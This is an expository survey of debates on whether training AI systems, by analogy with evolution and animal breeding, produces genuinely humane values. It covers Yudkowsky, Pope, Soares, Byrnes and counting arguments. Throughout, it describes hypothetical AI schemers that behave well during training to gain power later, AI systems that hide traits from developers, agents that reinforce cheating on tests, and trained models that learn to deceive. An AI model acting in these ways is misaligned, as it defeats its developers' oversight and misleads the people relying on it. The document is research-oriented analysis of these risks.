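Narrower evolutionary arguments undermine only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not the case for universal benevolence. François Jaquet argues that it undermines people's preference for their own species. If these arguments are right, caring about the weak is still an ideal but favouring one's own kind is not. Humans would then be judged by a stricter standard and meet it less well than they thought.

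Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Sharon Street, who developed one of the best-known debunking arguments, takes this view. If so, different courses of evolution would lead to different moral facts, and the loyal cannibals might be right by their standard. Dale and Saad reply that this doesn't protect every evolved value. Suppose somebody believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief after learning and thinking about how it evolved. If moral facts are whatever people would accept after such reflection, the belief was mistaken even though it came from the person's own attitudes.

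How much this matters depends on how wrong human values are. Dale and Saad say that human values might be somewhat mistaken and still lead to tolerable outcomes. Human values might also be so wrong that an AI acting on them would cause a moral catastrophe, though perhaps no worse than the catastrophes people already cause by acting on the same values. In that case, an AI as humane as a typical person would not be humane enough.

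### The opposite inference

Pessimists also argue from human evolution. Natural selection selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, but humans don't pursue it. They conclude that trained agents won't pursue what their trainers reward either, even if the trainers reward kindness.

Humans don't maximize fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, another page of their book's supplement, that sperm banks have to pay their donors. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* notes that most men have one or two children but could have hundreds by donating sperm. Almost no men donate, even though having two hundred children instead of two would be a hundredfold gain. By comparison, the genes that let adults digest milk spread rapidly with an advantage of about 5%.

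Some people want children very much, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they want to spread their genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted with it, even though it would end the family's genetic line. They fear an AI could care about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness. It would then invent something that was to friendliness what contraception is to reproduction, and people would find the result worthless.

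Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human goals diverged from fitness late and quickly, with contraception and other modern technology, after people had become very capable. This did not happen as soon as people took up farming. An AI could similarly behave well throughout its training and then stop when it gained new options.

Suppose one hypothesis is that learned goals depart from the selection criterion 99% of the time, and another is that they do so half the time. The departure seen in humans is about twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so someone who began undecided between the two should now be about 66% confident in the first. The human case is much stronger evidence against the view that agents nearly always adopt the criterion, because the human result would be very surprising if goals departed from it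 only 1% of the time. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will want whatever they reward, but the human case doesn't show that it never will.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the human case is only "one data point", but he thinks people should give it a lot of weight because it is the only time an outer process of optimization has produced general intelligence. He also has an argument that doesn't depend on the number of cases. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer are goes hungry, but there is no similar correction for a wrong goal that has led to the right behaviour in every situation so far. This is a good reason to expect some agents to learn the wrong goal, though it doesn't show how many will.

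The pessimistic inference also lacks a clear standard of success, because natural selection never specified a goal. Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, suggests that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist. Humans may be doing very well by that measure, since they could spread to other galaxies. One reader objected that this was simply group selection renamed. Another thought the question had no right answer. In the past, selection rewarded only genes made of DNA, which is consistent with favouring either DNA alone or anything that copies itself.

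Even if Grace is right, her measure gives little reassurance about AI. Survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so it's no surprise that humans want them, and an AI might want them too without caring about anyone.

Even if trained agents won't pursue what their trainers score, it doesn't follow that they won't be humane. Humans departed from their selection criterion, and some of them became kind to strangers and animals in the process. But that criterion never included kindness, so departing from it could hardly make them less kind than it required. If developers reward kindness itself, an agent that departs from what they reward could easily lose some of that kindness.

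### Are humans aligned well enough?

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that pessimists leave out part of the evidence. Many people stop using contraception because they want a family, and some go through painful and expensive fertility treatment. Most people neither abandon reproduction nor sacrifice everything to it, and they spend some of their time protecting tigers and buying malaria nets. The author compares this to a paperclip-making AI that produces a few million paperclips and then gets distracted by YouTube. Such an AI wouldn't be ideal, but it would be far better than one that destroyed the world for paperclips.

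The author suggests several explanations. Human rewards may have a ceiling, so that having sixteen children feels no better than having three. People may not be clever enough to think of the worst options. Or evolution may already have removed those who wanted sex but not families. Developers might be able to build a similar ceiling into an AI's rewards, but the second explanation offers no protection from a superintelligence, which would be clever enough to think of the worst options.

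Critics reply that people who average fewer than two children are not doing moderately well by natural selection's standard. If each generation has 1.5 children per woman and needs 2.1 to replace itself, the population falls to about 3% of its size in ten generations. If this continued, the population would still die out, only later than if people had no children. The author answers that having no children would be a much worse failure, and that people could have a few more without much trouble.

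The reply also conflates success by the selection criterion with success by human standards. Wanting children partly meets the selection criterion, but protecting tigers doesn't, because it uses resources without spreading anyone's genes. One commenter therefore calls human niceness a cautionary tale, in which motives appeared that went against evolution's incentives. People's desire to protect tigers is evidence that a departure from the criterion can be good by human standards, but not that humans stayed close to the criterion.

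Other commenters think the argument over evolution's aims distracts from more useful evidence. Whatever the reason human kindness evolved, the human brain now learns to be kind fairly reliably, and researchers can study how. One commenter notes that the Wright brothers learned about flight by studying birds and didn't have to evolve them again. Another points out that blind people don't seem to care less about others than sighted people do, although they must miss whatever rewards the brain attaches to seeing faces. So kindness may survive considerable changes in how a person learns.

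One commenter estimates how far human learning is from what AI developers need. If 1 person in 1,024 is as nice as developers want an AI to be, picking the nicest of 1,024 people would be enough. This takes only 10 bits of selection, since 2^10 = 1,024, and picking the best of a random sample is a very inefficient way to improve anything. The estimate is encouraging if developers can start with something like a human mind. They would also have to recognise the nicest person, and the commenter grants that they might select for something easier to observe instead.

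In a related argument, Quintin Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* says that learning within a lifetime should count for more than evolution as evidence of how an agent's values relate to what it was rewarded for. Researchers can observe and experiment on how people learn, but they can't rerun human evolution or measure all the pressures that shaped people's values. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope also argues that the sudden rise in human abilities had causes specific to evolution.

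Pope's proposal replaces one case with billions, since in every childhood a learning process produces values. It also avoids some of the observer problem, because researchers can study cruel people as well as kind ones. But all these children start with human brains, and most grow up among people who love them. Studying them can show which experiences make humans kinder, but not whether the same experiences would make a mind that began without human drives kinder.

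## How far does AI training resemble natural selection?

Pope considers childhood a better model for AI than evolution because gradient descent changes a network's weights, which store what the network has learned, much as the connections between neurons do in a brain. Natural selection changes genomes, which build brains that acquire their opinions and affections through experience. The nearest thing to a genome in AI is the training code, which engineers write.

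| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome, which builds a brain that learns | The weights, which hold what the network has learned |
| Feedback from one step | How many offspring each animal leaves | A gradient, with one number for every weight |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The developers |
| Is the criterion constant? | No, it shifts with climate, food and rivals | Roughly, within one stage of training |
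| Does the learner meet the intended goal in its data? | No, human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness | Yes, human writing is full of human values |

### What a single step can change

Natural selection gets little information from each life. Suppose every couple in a stable population has four children, two of whom have children themselves. By a rough but common measure, selecting half of the candidates supplies one bit of information, since log₂(4/2) = 1. That one bit reflects the combined effect of everything that affected survival, including teeth and temperament. By contrast, one step of gradient descent on a network with a billion weights yields a billion numbers. Many of them are noisy or redundant, but together they show how to change the whole network at once.

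Some kinds of AI training provide much less feedback than others. A model that learns to predict text gets a correction at every word. An agent in reinforcement learning may write software for an hour and receive only a pass or fail, which is at most one bit. The algorithm then strengthens or weakens everything the agent did during that hour, so if the agent passed by cheating, the algorithm strengthens the cheating too. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than text prediction is.

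In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky suggested that the narrow channel gave natural selection an advantage by leading it to simpler solutions. He expected gradient descent to produce something weirder. Pope sees no reason to expect this, since gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simple functions. He thinks the more important difference is that evolution tuned a learning process, while gradient descent shapes the trained model itself.

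### Two training runs

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect this point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolution's standards. Pope attributes this to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time natural selection takes to adjust the genome once, but what the animal learned is lost when it dies. If humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, culture would move about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

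AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large network and keep the result. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in human evolution, they would have to build a learner whose own rewards left out human values, let it do billions of times more learning than the process that designed it, and never step in.

Critics answer that animals pass on more than Pope allows, since parents teach their young and beavers leave dams behind. This weakens his explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly, but his point about goals doesn't depend on that explanation. Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, with nearly the same code and different data, because nobody alive today learned anything on the ancestral savannah. People often describe the savannah instead as humanity's training and the modern city as its deployment, as if one trained system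 had moved from the first to the second. Two systems that learn from different data will usually differ from each other more than one system changes when it meets something new. Anyone who confuses the two cases will expect trained AI systems to be less stable than they are.

The two human runs do share the circuits that determine what feels rewarding, and natural selection shaped those circuits in surroundings that have largely disappeared. Similarly, a developer's reward function will keep giving rewards in situations the developer never imagined. Unlike natural selection, the developer can look at the results and change the function during training. Evolution is therefore a reasonable warning about badly chosen rewards, but weak evidence about how a finished network will behave in new situations.

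### The dispute over ice cream

Yudkowsky often illustrates the problem with ice cream. Human tastes evolved when the best foods available were things like honey, fruit and cooked gazelle, yet people ended up craving ice cream, which did not exist then.

Pope thinks ordinary reinforcement explains the craving for ice cream. When somebody eats it, the reward circuits fire, and that person becomes more likely to look for it again. Without the reward, the craving would not develop. He concludes that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this can be difficult, because developers often train a second network to give out the rewards and don't know exactly what it will reward. They also have to recognise bad actions. A person who rates thousands of answers will sometimes reward a falsehood because it is persuasive, and the network learns from the rating regardless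 of what the rater intended.

A reader of Pope's critique pointed out a factual problem with the ice cream example. Ice cream is only about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while a mixture of half honey and half animal fat, which human ancestors could have made, would be about 41% sugar and 50% fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought the analogy survived and had, if anything, become more meaningful. People prefer a food whose appeal depends partly on its being frozen, and nothing obvious about the ancestral diet would have led anyone to predict that.

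His 2025 book with Soares uses the revised example. *And it was surprisingly good* explains that an alien who studied human evolution would predict that people want bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. The writer made the dish and enjoyed it, so the alien would not have been far wrong. It would have predicted the taste for sugar, fat and salt, but not that people would want the food cold.

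How much such a miss matters depends on what the AI gets wrong. People could live with an AI that cared about them, even if it had odd ideas about comfort, but not with one that cared only about their smiles.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that their case is more an extended metaphor than an argument, and that they offer no theory that data could refute. This criticism is fair for the ice cream example, because Yudkowsky chose it knowing how it turned out. Researchers who train a network can write down beforehand what they expect it to pursue, then check.

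### Was genetic fitness ever the target?

Some critics of the analogy also deny that natural selection had one constant criterion for humans to depart from. In their view, genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what selection favours.

They illustrate this with a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 to choose from. One gene affects colour, and each moth carries two copies of it. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two pale copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 that have one copy of each kind and 8 of the 16 that have two dark copies. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, which gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. These fitnesses only measure how strongly the breeder preferred pale moths.

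The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting, and the trait they select for can change. Dark peppered moths were rare in England until factory soot blackened the trees and made pale moths easier to spot. When the air became cleaner, pale moths regained the advantage. In some bacteria, the favoured trait changes in a cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills off its rivals. It then does better without the poison, because every survivor is immune, and later without the antidote, because none of them makes the poison. Making both then becomes an advantage again.

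If natural selection favoured many separate things, caring about one's children was one of them, and most people still care about theirs. The critics conclude that a developer who rewards the same thing throughout training should get a result that matches what was rewarded more closely than evolution's did.

Defenders of the analogy reply that it doesn't require a constant criterion, only drives abstract enough to produce new behaviour when circumstances change. Fear of death, curiosity and sympathy are old, but they led people to wipe out smallpox only in modern times. An AI with equally abstract drives might act in ways unlike anything in its training. The critics answer that ancient people would have welcomed the end of smallpox, so human drives have stayed recognisable. Similar continuity in an AI would be reassuring only if its drives were good in the first place.

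The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The main proponent of the moth argument accepts that behaviour can drift when circumstances change, and denies only that human history shows catastrophic drift to be the normal result. The criterion in AI training is also less constant than the argument assumes. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then to copy good answers, and then to earn high ratings or pass tests. They change the tests when models can pass them without doing the intended task.

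Pope has a simpler explanation of why humans don't pursue genetic fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so natural selection could not favour brains that formed goals around it. A network trained on human writing will have some concept of kindness before anyone rewards it for being kind, so AI training avoids this obstacle. But the network could use the concept only to predict people, without adopting kindness as a goal.

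### What share of the programs that pass a test is humane?

Pessimists have another argument that doesn't rely on evolution. They imagine that developers could list every program up to a certain length, test each one for kindness and pick one at random from those that passed. They then ask how likely that program is to be humane.

Suppose the agent that shares food with its neighbours can face only six situations, three with an observer and three without. A program is then a list that gives "share" or "keep" for each situation, so there are 2⁶ = 64 programs. The developers test the three observed situations and select every program that shares in all of them. Eight programs pass, and only one of them also shares in all three unobserved situations. With 100 unobserved situations, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the passing programs, or roughly one in 10³⁰, would always share.

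The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument of this kind about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that there are more schemers than AIs that behave well without scheming, in the sense that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas behaving well without scheming requires a fairly specific goal.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions are useless on any other problem. The network still learned to solve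 problems it had not seen.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded failure on examples outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. A network trained normally scored 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to good ones in the space of possible weights, yet normal training didn't produce them, so gradient descent evidently doesn't sample evenly from the networks that fit the data.

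If training favours simple rules, the odds for the food-sharing agent change completely. One way to model this is to give a program that takes L bits to describe a weight of 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves its chances. Here are the results for the eight programs that pass:

| Weighting | Always shares | Shares only when watched | The other six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight count equally | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
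| "Always share" takes 2 bits, "share when watched" 5, the others 8 each | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| "Share when watched" takes 2 bits, "always share" 5, the others 8 each | 10% | 82% | 8% |

The bottom row might apply to a network that had already learned from other data to please whoever was watching. All three rows use the same eight programs and test.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, compares this to Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if you pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint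 at random inside the circle.

In the discussion under the post, its author argues that most strings of DNA that could build something as intelligent as a mouse would build a legless blob of brain, yet evolution has produced plenty of clever animals with legs. A tiny share of the possibilities can become the usual outcome if the process favours it. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to create a process that favours AI systems that don't kill people.

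Defenders of counting have a good answer to the addition example, which is that weighting programs by simplicity is itself a form of counting, because a short description leaves more bits free to take any value. This version correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It could still predict bad goals, since there are many goals besides helpfulness, and almost any of them would give a sufficiently clever agent a reason to behave well during training. One defender admits that the argument offers negligible evidence if scheming is not a realistic possibility for other reasons.

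Another defender, replying to the 2026 post, puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in a number with thousands of zeros. The defender estimates that training on human text raises the chance to perhaps 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. These figures are admittedly made up for illustration. But if they are anywhere near right, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on the details of training and very little on how rare friendly networks are among random ones.

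Belrose and Pope go much further in the other direction and put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically at some subtle sign that it can escape. They only sketch this reason, however, and the addition experiment cannot support so low a figure. Its examples point to one simple rule, but an agent that shares food under observation could have learned either of two, and developers need to know what happens in that case.

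### The coin at the end of the level

In the early 2020s, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in such a situation. The agent played automatically generated levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. They found the same thing with a simulated mouse in a maze. After training with cheese that was always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

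This became a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. However, the agent learned to go right, a simple goal that anyone who looked at the levels could have guessed, rather than one of the countless bizarre goals that also fitted its training. The researchers largely fixed the problem by moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels.

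This remedy requires developers to notice what their training leaves ambiguous and to create situations that settle it. Creating those situations is easy when it only means moving a coin, but it may be hard when it means convincing a very capable agent that nobody is watching.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, proposes a remedy that doesn't require developers to spot the ambiguity themselves. Ordinary training maximizes the average score. If only one level in 10,000 separates the intended goal from another one, and each level is worth at most one point, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.0001 points on average, which creates almost no pressure to correct it. The researchers proved that an agent can keep the wrong goal under this kind of training, but not if training minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the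 best possible score on any level. In small simulated worlds, methods that select levels with a large shortfall were better at preventing goal misgeneralization than training on random levels, although they didn't always succeed. These methods still need the available levels to include some that separate the two goals, and the reward in those levels to be correct.

### Wild competition or breeding?

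Developers and customers also choose among finished AI systems, copying and building on the ones that do well and abandoning the rest. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this process meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and will therefore tend to favour selfishness. He doubts that kinship or reciprocity will make AI systems altruistic towards people once the systems surpass people in everything. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever agents help them beat their rivals. He also expects these agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality.

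*The Selfish Machine* replies that dogs meet the same conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from having puppies, so aggression towards people was a disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard present AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

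A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The outcome depends on what whoever does the selecting wants, and in a market no single person or company decides. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. They concede that AI has far more uses than an aircraft and that engineers understand neural networks less well than aircraft. Plane crashes are also widely reported, whereas customers may never discover that an AI system deceived them, and they may not mind if it harms somebody else.

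A clever AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would do this, but object that the scenario presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. This answers Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection building up selfishness over many generations of AI systems. But the danger remains, because an agent that wanted only to make paperclips would also have a reason to pretend. It could have acquired that goal by accident, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

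Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed with one another for money and computing time, selection would favour those best at surviving, and nobody would be selecting for gentleness.

### Foxes bred for tameness

The most famous attempt to breed animals for friendliness began in Siberia in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev selected 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after his death, described the method and results in a 1999 article. Every month, an experimenter offered each cub food by hand and tried to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers graded them for tameness and let only the tamest breed, typically no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief,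 so that any changes in temperament would be inherited.

Foxes in the lowest grade fled from people or bit them. By the sixth generation, some cubs whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs, so the researchers added a new top grade, the "domesticated elite". This grade included 18% of cubs in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By the time of Trut's article, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, it included 70–80%. Foxes in a separate line bred for aggression became fierce.

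Belyaev's foxes were not quite wild to begin with. Kathryn Lord and colleagues later traced their ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where some foxes were already tame decades before his experiment. The experiment still supports Boudry and Friederich's argument, because a few dozen generations of selection for tameness turned mostly fearful animals into friendly ones, and selection for aggression produced hostile ones.

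But Belyaev selected for tameness, which is much less than humane values. A fox that loves its keeper may still kill hens, and the monthly test would not have revealed this. The foxes also could not work out that acting friendly would allow them to breed, so friendly behaviour was good evidence of a friendly fox. An AI system that has read about how developers test AI systems may know which behaviour they are looking for, so its good behaviour may be weaker evidence of good values.

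## Would training that rewards cooperation produce lasting kindness?

Belyaev bred his foxes for tameness but never trained them. AI developers can also train a single system, rewarding it for how it treats others as it learns, somewhat as parents and playmates reward a child. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes a hopeful view of where such training could lead and then argues against it.

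On the hopeful view, a mind that develops among other agents learns that it does well when it treats them fairly and badly when it doesn't. There may be few ways to succeed under these conditions, and a common one may be to start caring about what others want. Developers who aimed for this might get an AI that cared about people, even if it didn't share their taste in art or jokes. Humans offer some support for this idea. People are good at spotting cheats and at telling who really cares about them, and psychopaths remain a small minority, which suggests that callousness isn't simply an improvement on ordinary human psychology.

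Soares pieced this view together from the ideas of several people, including advocates of shard theory, which explains an agent's values by the rewards it receives while learning. He thinks the view is wrong and sees little hope in it.

### Honesty can do the work of kindness

Kindness presumably helped human ancestors by making them better allies, but an agent can become a good ally in other ways. Soares suggests a long record of honesty, a mind that others can read, or an immediate merger with any potential ally. If a trading agent always delivered on time, published its plans and paid compensation for its mistakes, its partners could rely on it completely even if it didn't care what happened to them. Training that rewards reliable dealing would reward this agent as much as a kind one.

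Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human social instincts, similarly doubts that living among others is enough to make an agent kind. Craft brewers work with yeast repeatedly, and both benefit, but the brewers needn't feel anything for the yeast. People learn to use and repair pocket calculators without growing attached to them. Byrnes also thinks that AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, would not have become kind even if it had trained with other agents. A reader objected that one player's win at Go is always the other's loss, and that a game with room for mutual gain would teach the program to accommodate other players. Byrnes replied that it would learn to predict their moves, but would have no reason to accommodate their wishes unless they could take revenge.

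*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) fits his prediction. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on games such as Avalon, in which players with secret roles try to work out who is on whose side. The trained agents became particularly good at inferring roles from the discussion and predicting what others would do. They also learned to sway other players' votes when they were rewarded for it. These skills could be used to help people or to deceive them.

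A reviewer of much of the writing on shard theory agreed with Soares that repeating the pressures that made humans kind would be a doomed plan, because the process could turn out in many other ways. But the reviewer thought researchers could instead study the machinery behind human social instincts and build something that works like it. This is a good reply, but the reviewer concedes that rewarding cooperation may not be enough, so the hope of lasting kindness depends on how engineers design the learner.

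### How much of human kindness has to carry over?

Human kindness has many details that could vary, such as how far an agent takes on another's goals, how long its patience lasts, and what sorts of cheating it notices. Soares expects that a very different mind would settle these details very differently, and that people might not recognise the result as kindness. For example, a nursing AI might take on a patient's wish to avoid pain, but not her wish to stay awake and talk to her family. It would keep her sedated, even though it cared about her in a way.

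Power also corrupts people, but other people have some idea of what to watch for. Soares worries that a slightly different kind of power could corrupt an AI in a slightly different way, and that nobody would have guarded against it.

The reviewer replied that the accidents of human ancestry matter only through the brains they produced. An engineer who understood how those brains work could reproduce the relevant part without using DNA or slow neurons, and without knowing why it evolved. The reviewer didn't want to copy everyday human niceness anyway, and thought getting an agent to care about others for their own sake at all was one of the hard parts.

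Another commenter asked Soares to defend the assumption that small differences in the details matter so much. Soares's examples show that some versions of kindness would be dangerous, but not how many. If most versions led to tolerable treatment, developers could still succeed even if the kindness they produced was very different from what they intended.

Someone else in the discussion suggested that an AI could try to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they want, without having to know what that is. Human altruism may already work a little like this, since people help animals whose wants are very unlike their own. A critic answered that the easiest way to make people more capable might be to change them so much that they no longer wanted the same things. The proposer replied that it would be easier for the AI to make itself more capable and act on people's behalf. The critic agreed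 that this would be easier, but pointed out that training could still produce an agent that earns high rewards for now and does what it likes later.

### Feeling what others feel

Soares finds it plausible that people model one another with the same machinery they use to model themselves. Human brains are much alike, so this is an easy shortcut, and it may be why imagining someone else's burnt hand is unpleasant. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or several separate mechanisms that each serve some of its functions. It could then predict a person's suffering accurately without the prediction triggering any aversion of its own.

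Suppose a delivery robot has learned to avoid only a flat battery. It predicts what other robots will do by running its own battery circuits on their situation, and as a side effect it comes to avoid leaving them stranded. It also knows that a woman with a broken leg will cry out and stop walking. But she has no battery, so this way of predicting behavior gives the robot no reason to help her.

Soares presents a lack of empathy in AI systems as one example of how the same training could have different effects on differently built minds, not as a certainty. The reviewer accepted this and argued that if kindness depends on using one's own mental machinery to model others, engineers should build AI systems that do so. The reviewer also expected AI research to move in that direction, because machine learning takes easy shortcuts. However, if an AI mostly deals with copies of itself, the shortcut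 might lead it to care about the copies but not about people.

### Would kindness survive reflection?

An agent that picks up its goals piecemeal will probably have some that conflict. Once it can examine itself, it may try to resolve the conflicts, and Soares argues that the result could depend on small differences in how it does this. He imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices that it ignores people far away, it could extend its kindness to them, as Singer would recommend, or drop the kindness. Another AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people but recommend harsh actions when it thinks about abstract game theory. It might decide that the game theory was right and replace its kindness with other ways of being a useful partner.

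The same thing can happen to people's unkind motives. Soares describes somebody who enjoys mocking a rival group but has a slight doubt about it. The pleasure is stronger than the doubt, but the person sides with the doubt after reflection and eventually stops.

The best reply resembles the story of Gandhi and the pill. The reviewer argued that an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try to avoid any change that it can foresee would remove its altruism. Another commenter asked what standard an agent would use to give up something it wanted for its own sake. While tidying up its plans, an agent might drop something it valued only as a means once it stopped being useful, but that reason doesn't apply to a final goal.

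Both replies assume that kindness has already become a final goal. The reviewer suggested that Soares was thinking of an earlier stage, when an AI has some kindness but doesn't yet endorse it, and agreed that preserving a value through this stage is probably not trivial.

A small calculation shows what could go wrong. Suppose the food-sharing agent in the village has learned some concern for its neighbours and some desire for reward, and it considers removing the concern:

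| Choice | Meals for neighbours | Units of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the concern | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the concern | 4 | 13 |

Let a be the weight the agent puts on each meal when it makes this decision, and b the weight it puts on each unit of reward. Keeping the concern scores 10a + 10b and removing it scores 4a + 13b, so the agent keeps it if a is more than half of b. The agent can therefore choose to keep even a fairly weak concern. But if it feels the concern only when a hungry neighbour is in sight, a is zero while it plans alone, and it will remove the concern no matter how strongly it would feel it with a neighbour present.

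Developers could also prevent an AI from changing itself. One commenter proposed keeping it in a secure environment where it could suggest improvements for people to study before trying. If researchers could contain the AI, this would give them time to see whether it would keep its kindness.

### Designing social drives on purpose

Byrnes agrees with Soares that a blind, evolution-like search is a bad way to get kind AI systems, even in an environment that rewards cooperation. Such a search would try many reward functions, train an agent with each, and keep those whose agents did best. It would therefore keep any drive that made agents successful, whether or not it was kind. It would also be extremely expensive, since 1,000 generations of 100 candidates would take 100,000 training runs. Human programmers already write effective reward functions, and Byrnes thinks they could do better than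 a blind search here too, if they can work out how.

In the discussion of Soares's essay, Byrnes said he was spending 80% of his time working on how innate drives give rise to human social instincts. He hopes for a science that can predict what an AI with certain drives, trained in a certain environment, will come to want. Developers could then choose the drives and the environment to get the result they want.

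Writing a social drive into a reward function is harder than writing a score for a video game, which a program can compute by counting events in the game. In Byrnes's view, a social drive has to respond partly to what the agent believes, such as that a friend is unhappy. The reward function therefore needs access to the agent's learned picture of the world, and programmers can't know in advance how the agent will store that belief.

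He doesn't want to copy human drives exactly, which he calls "almost definitely a very bad plan". Human drives may work only in someone with a human body who grows up at human speed in a human family. But if researchers understood these drives, they could adapt them or find a quite different design with a similar result.

Psychopaths may be evidence for Byrnes's view that drives matter. Many of them grow up among people who reward kindness and punish cruelty, yet still feel little for others. Byrnes suspects, with low confidence, that the typical psychopath has unusually low physiological arousal, which would affect what they find rewarding. If he is right, a social upbringing isn't enough to produce kindness in a mind with unsuitable drives.

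A critic objected that an AI's character can also come from its training data. A small model trained on children's stories learns to tell stories, although its code contains nothing about storytelling. The critic expected capable AI systems to learn from many real interactions with other agents, and would be surprised if universal callousness were the only stable result. That is a reasonable expectation about how the systems would behave, but agents can come to treat each other fairly because it benefits them, not because they are kind.

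### Agents that learn by playing each other

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have trained agents in games that mix conflict with mutual gain. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to Sandholm and Crites's 1996 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Small neural networks that each learn to maximize their own reward in this game tend to end up always defecting.

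In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so reinforcement learning strengthens it. When both agents learn this way, each ends up earning 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. Tit-for-tat would prevent this, but ordinary learning usually reaches constant defection before either agent learns to retaliate.

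In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues got around the problem with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes account of how its actions will change what the other learns. Agents trained this way learned to play tit-for-tat. But LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for large language models.

Unlike the small networks, language models have already learned human social norms when this training begins. Piche and colleagues tested whether those norms would keep them from learning to play greedily. They trained open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three games, and rewarded each agent only for its own score. They disguised the prisoner's dilemma by calling the moves A and B. In that game, every model at first did better than constant defection, then drifted towards it. Training led to greedy play in the other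 two games as well.

Their most elaborate game is Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players receive secret rock-paper-scissors hands, exchange messages and say how many of ten coins they want. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If both claim all ten, they get five each, for an average of 27.5 points per player. If they let the winner take all ten, the average is 50, and both players benefit over many rounds. After ordinary training, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then each claimed all the coins.

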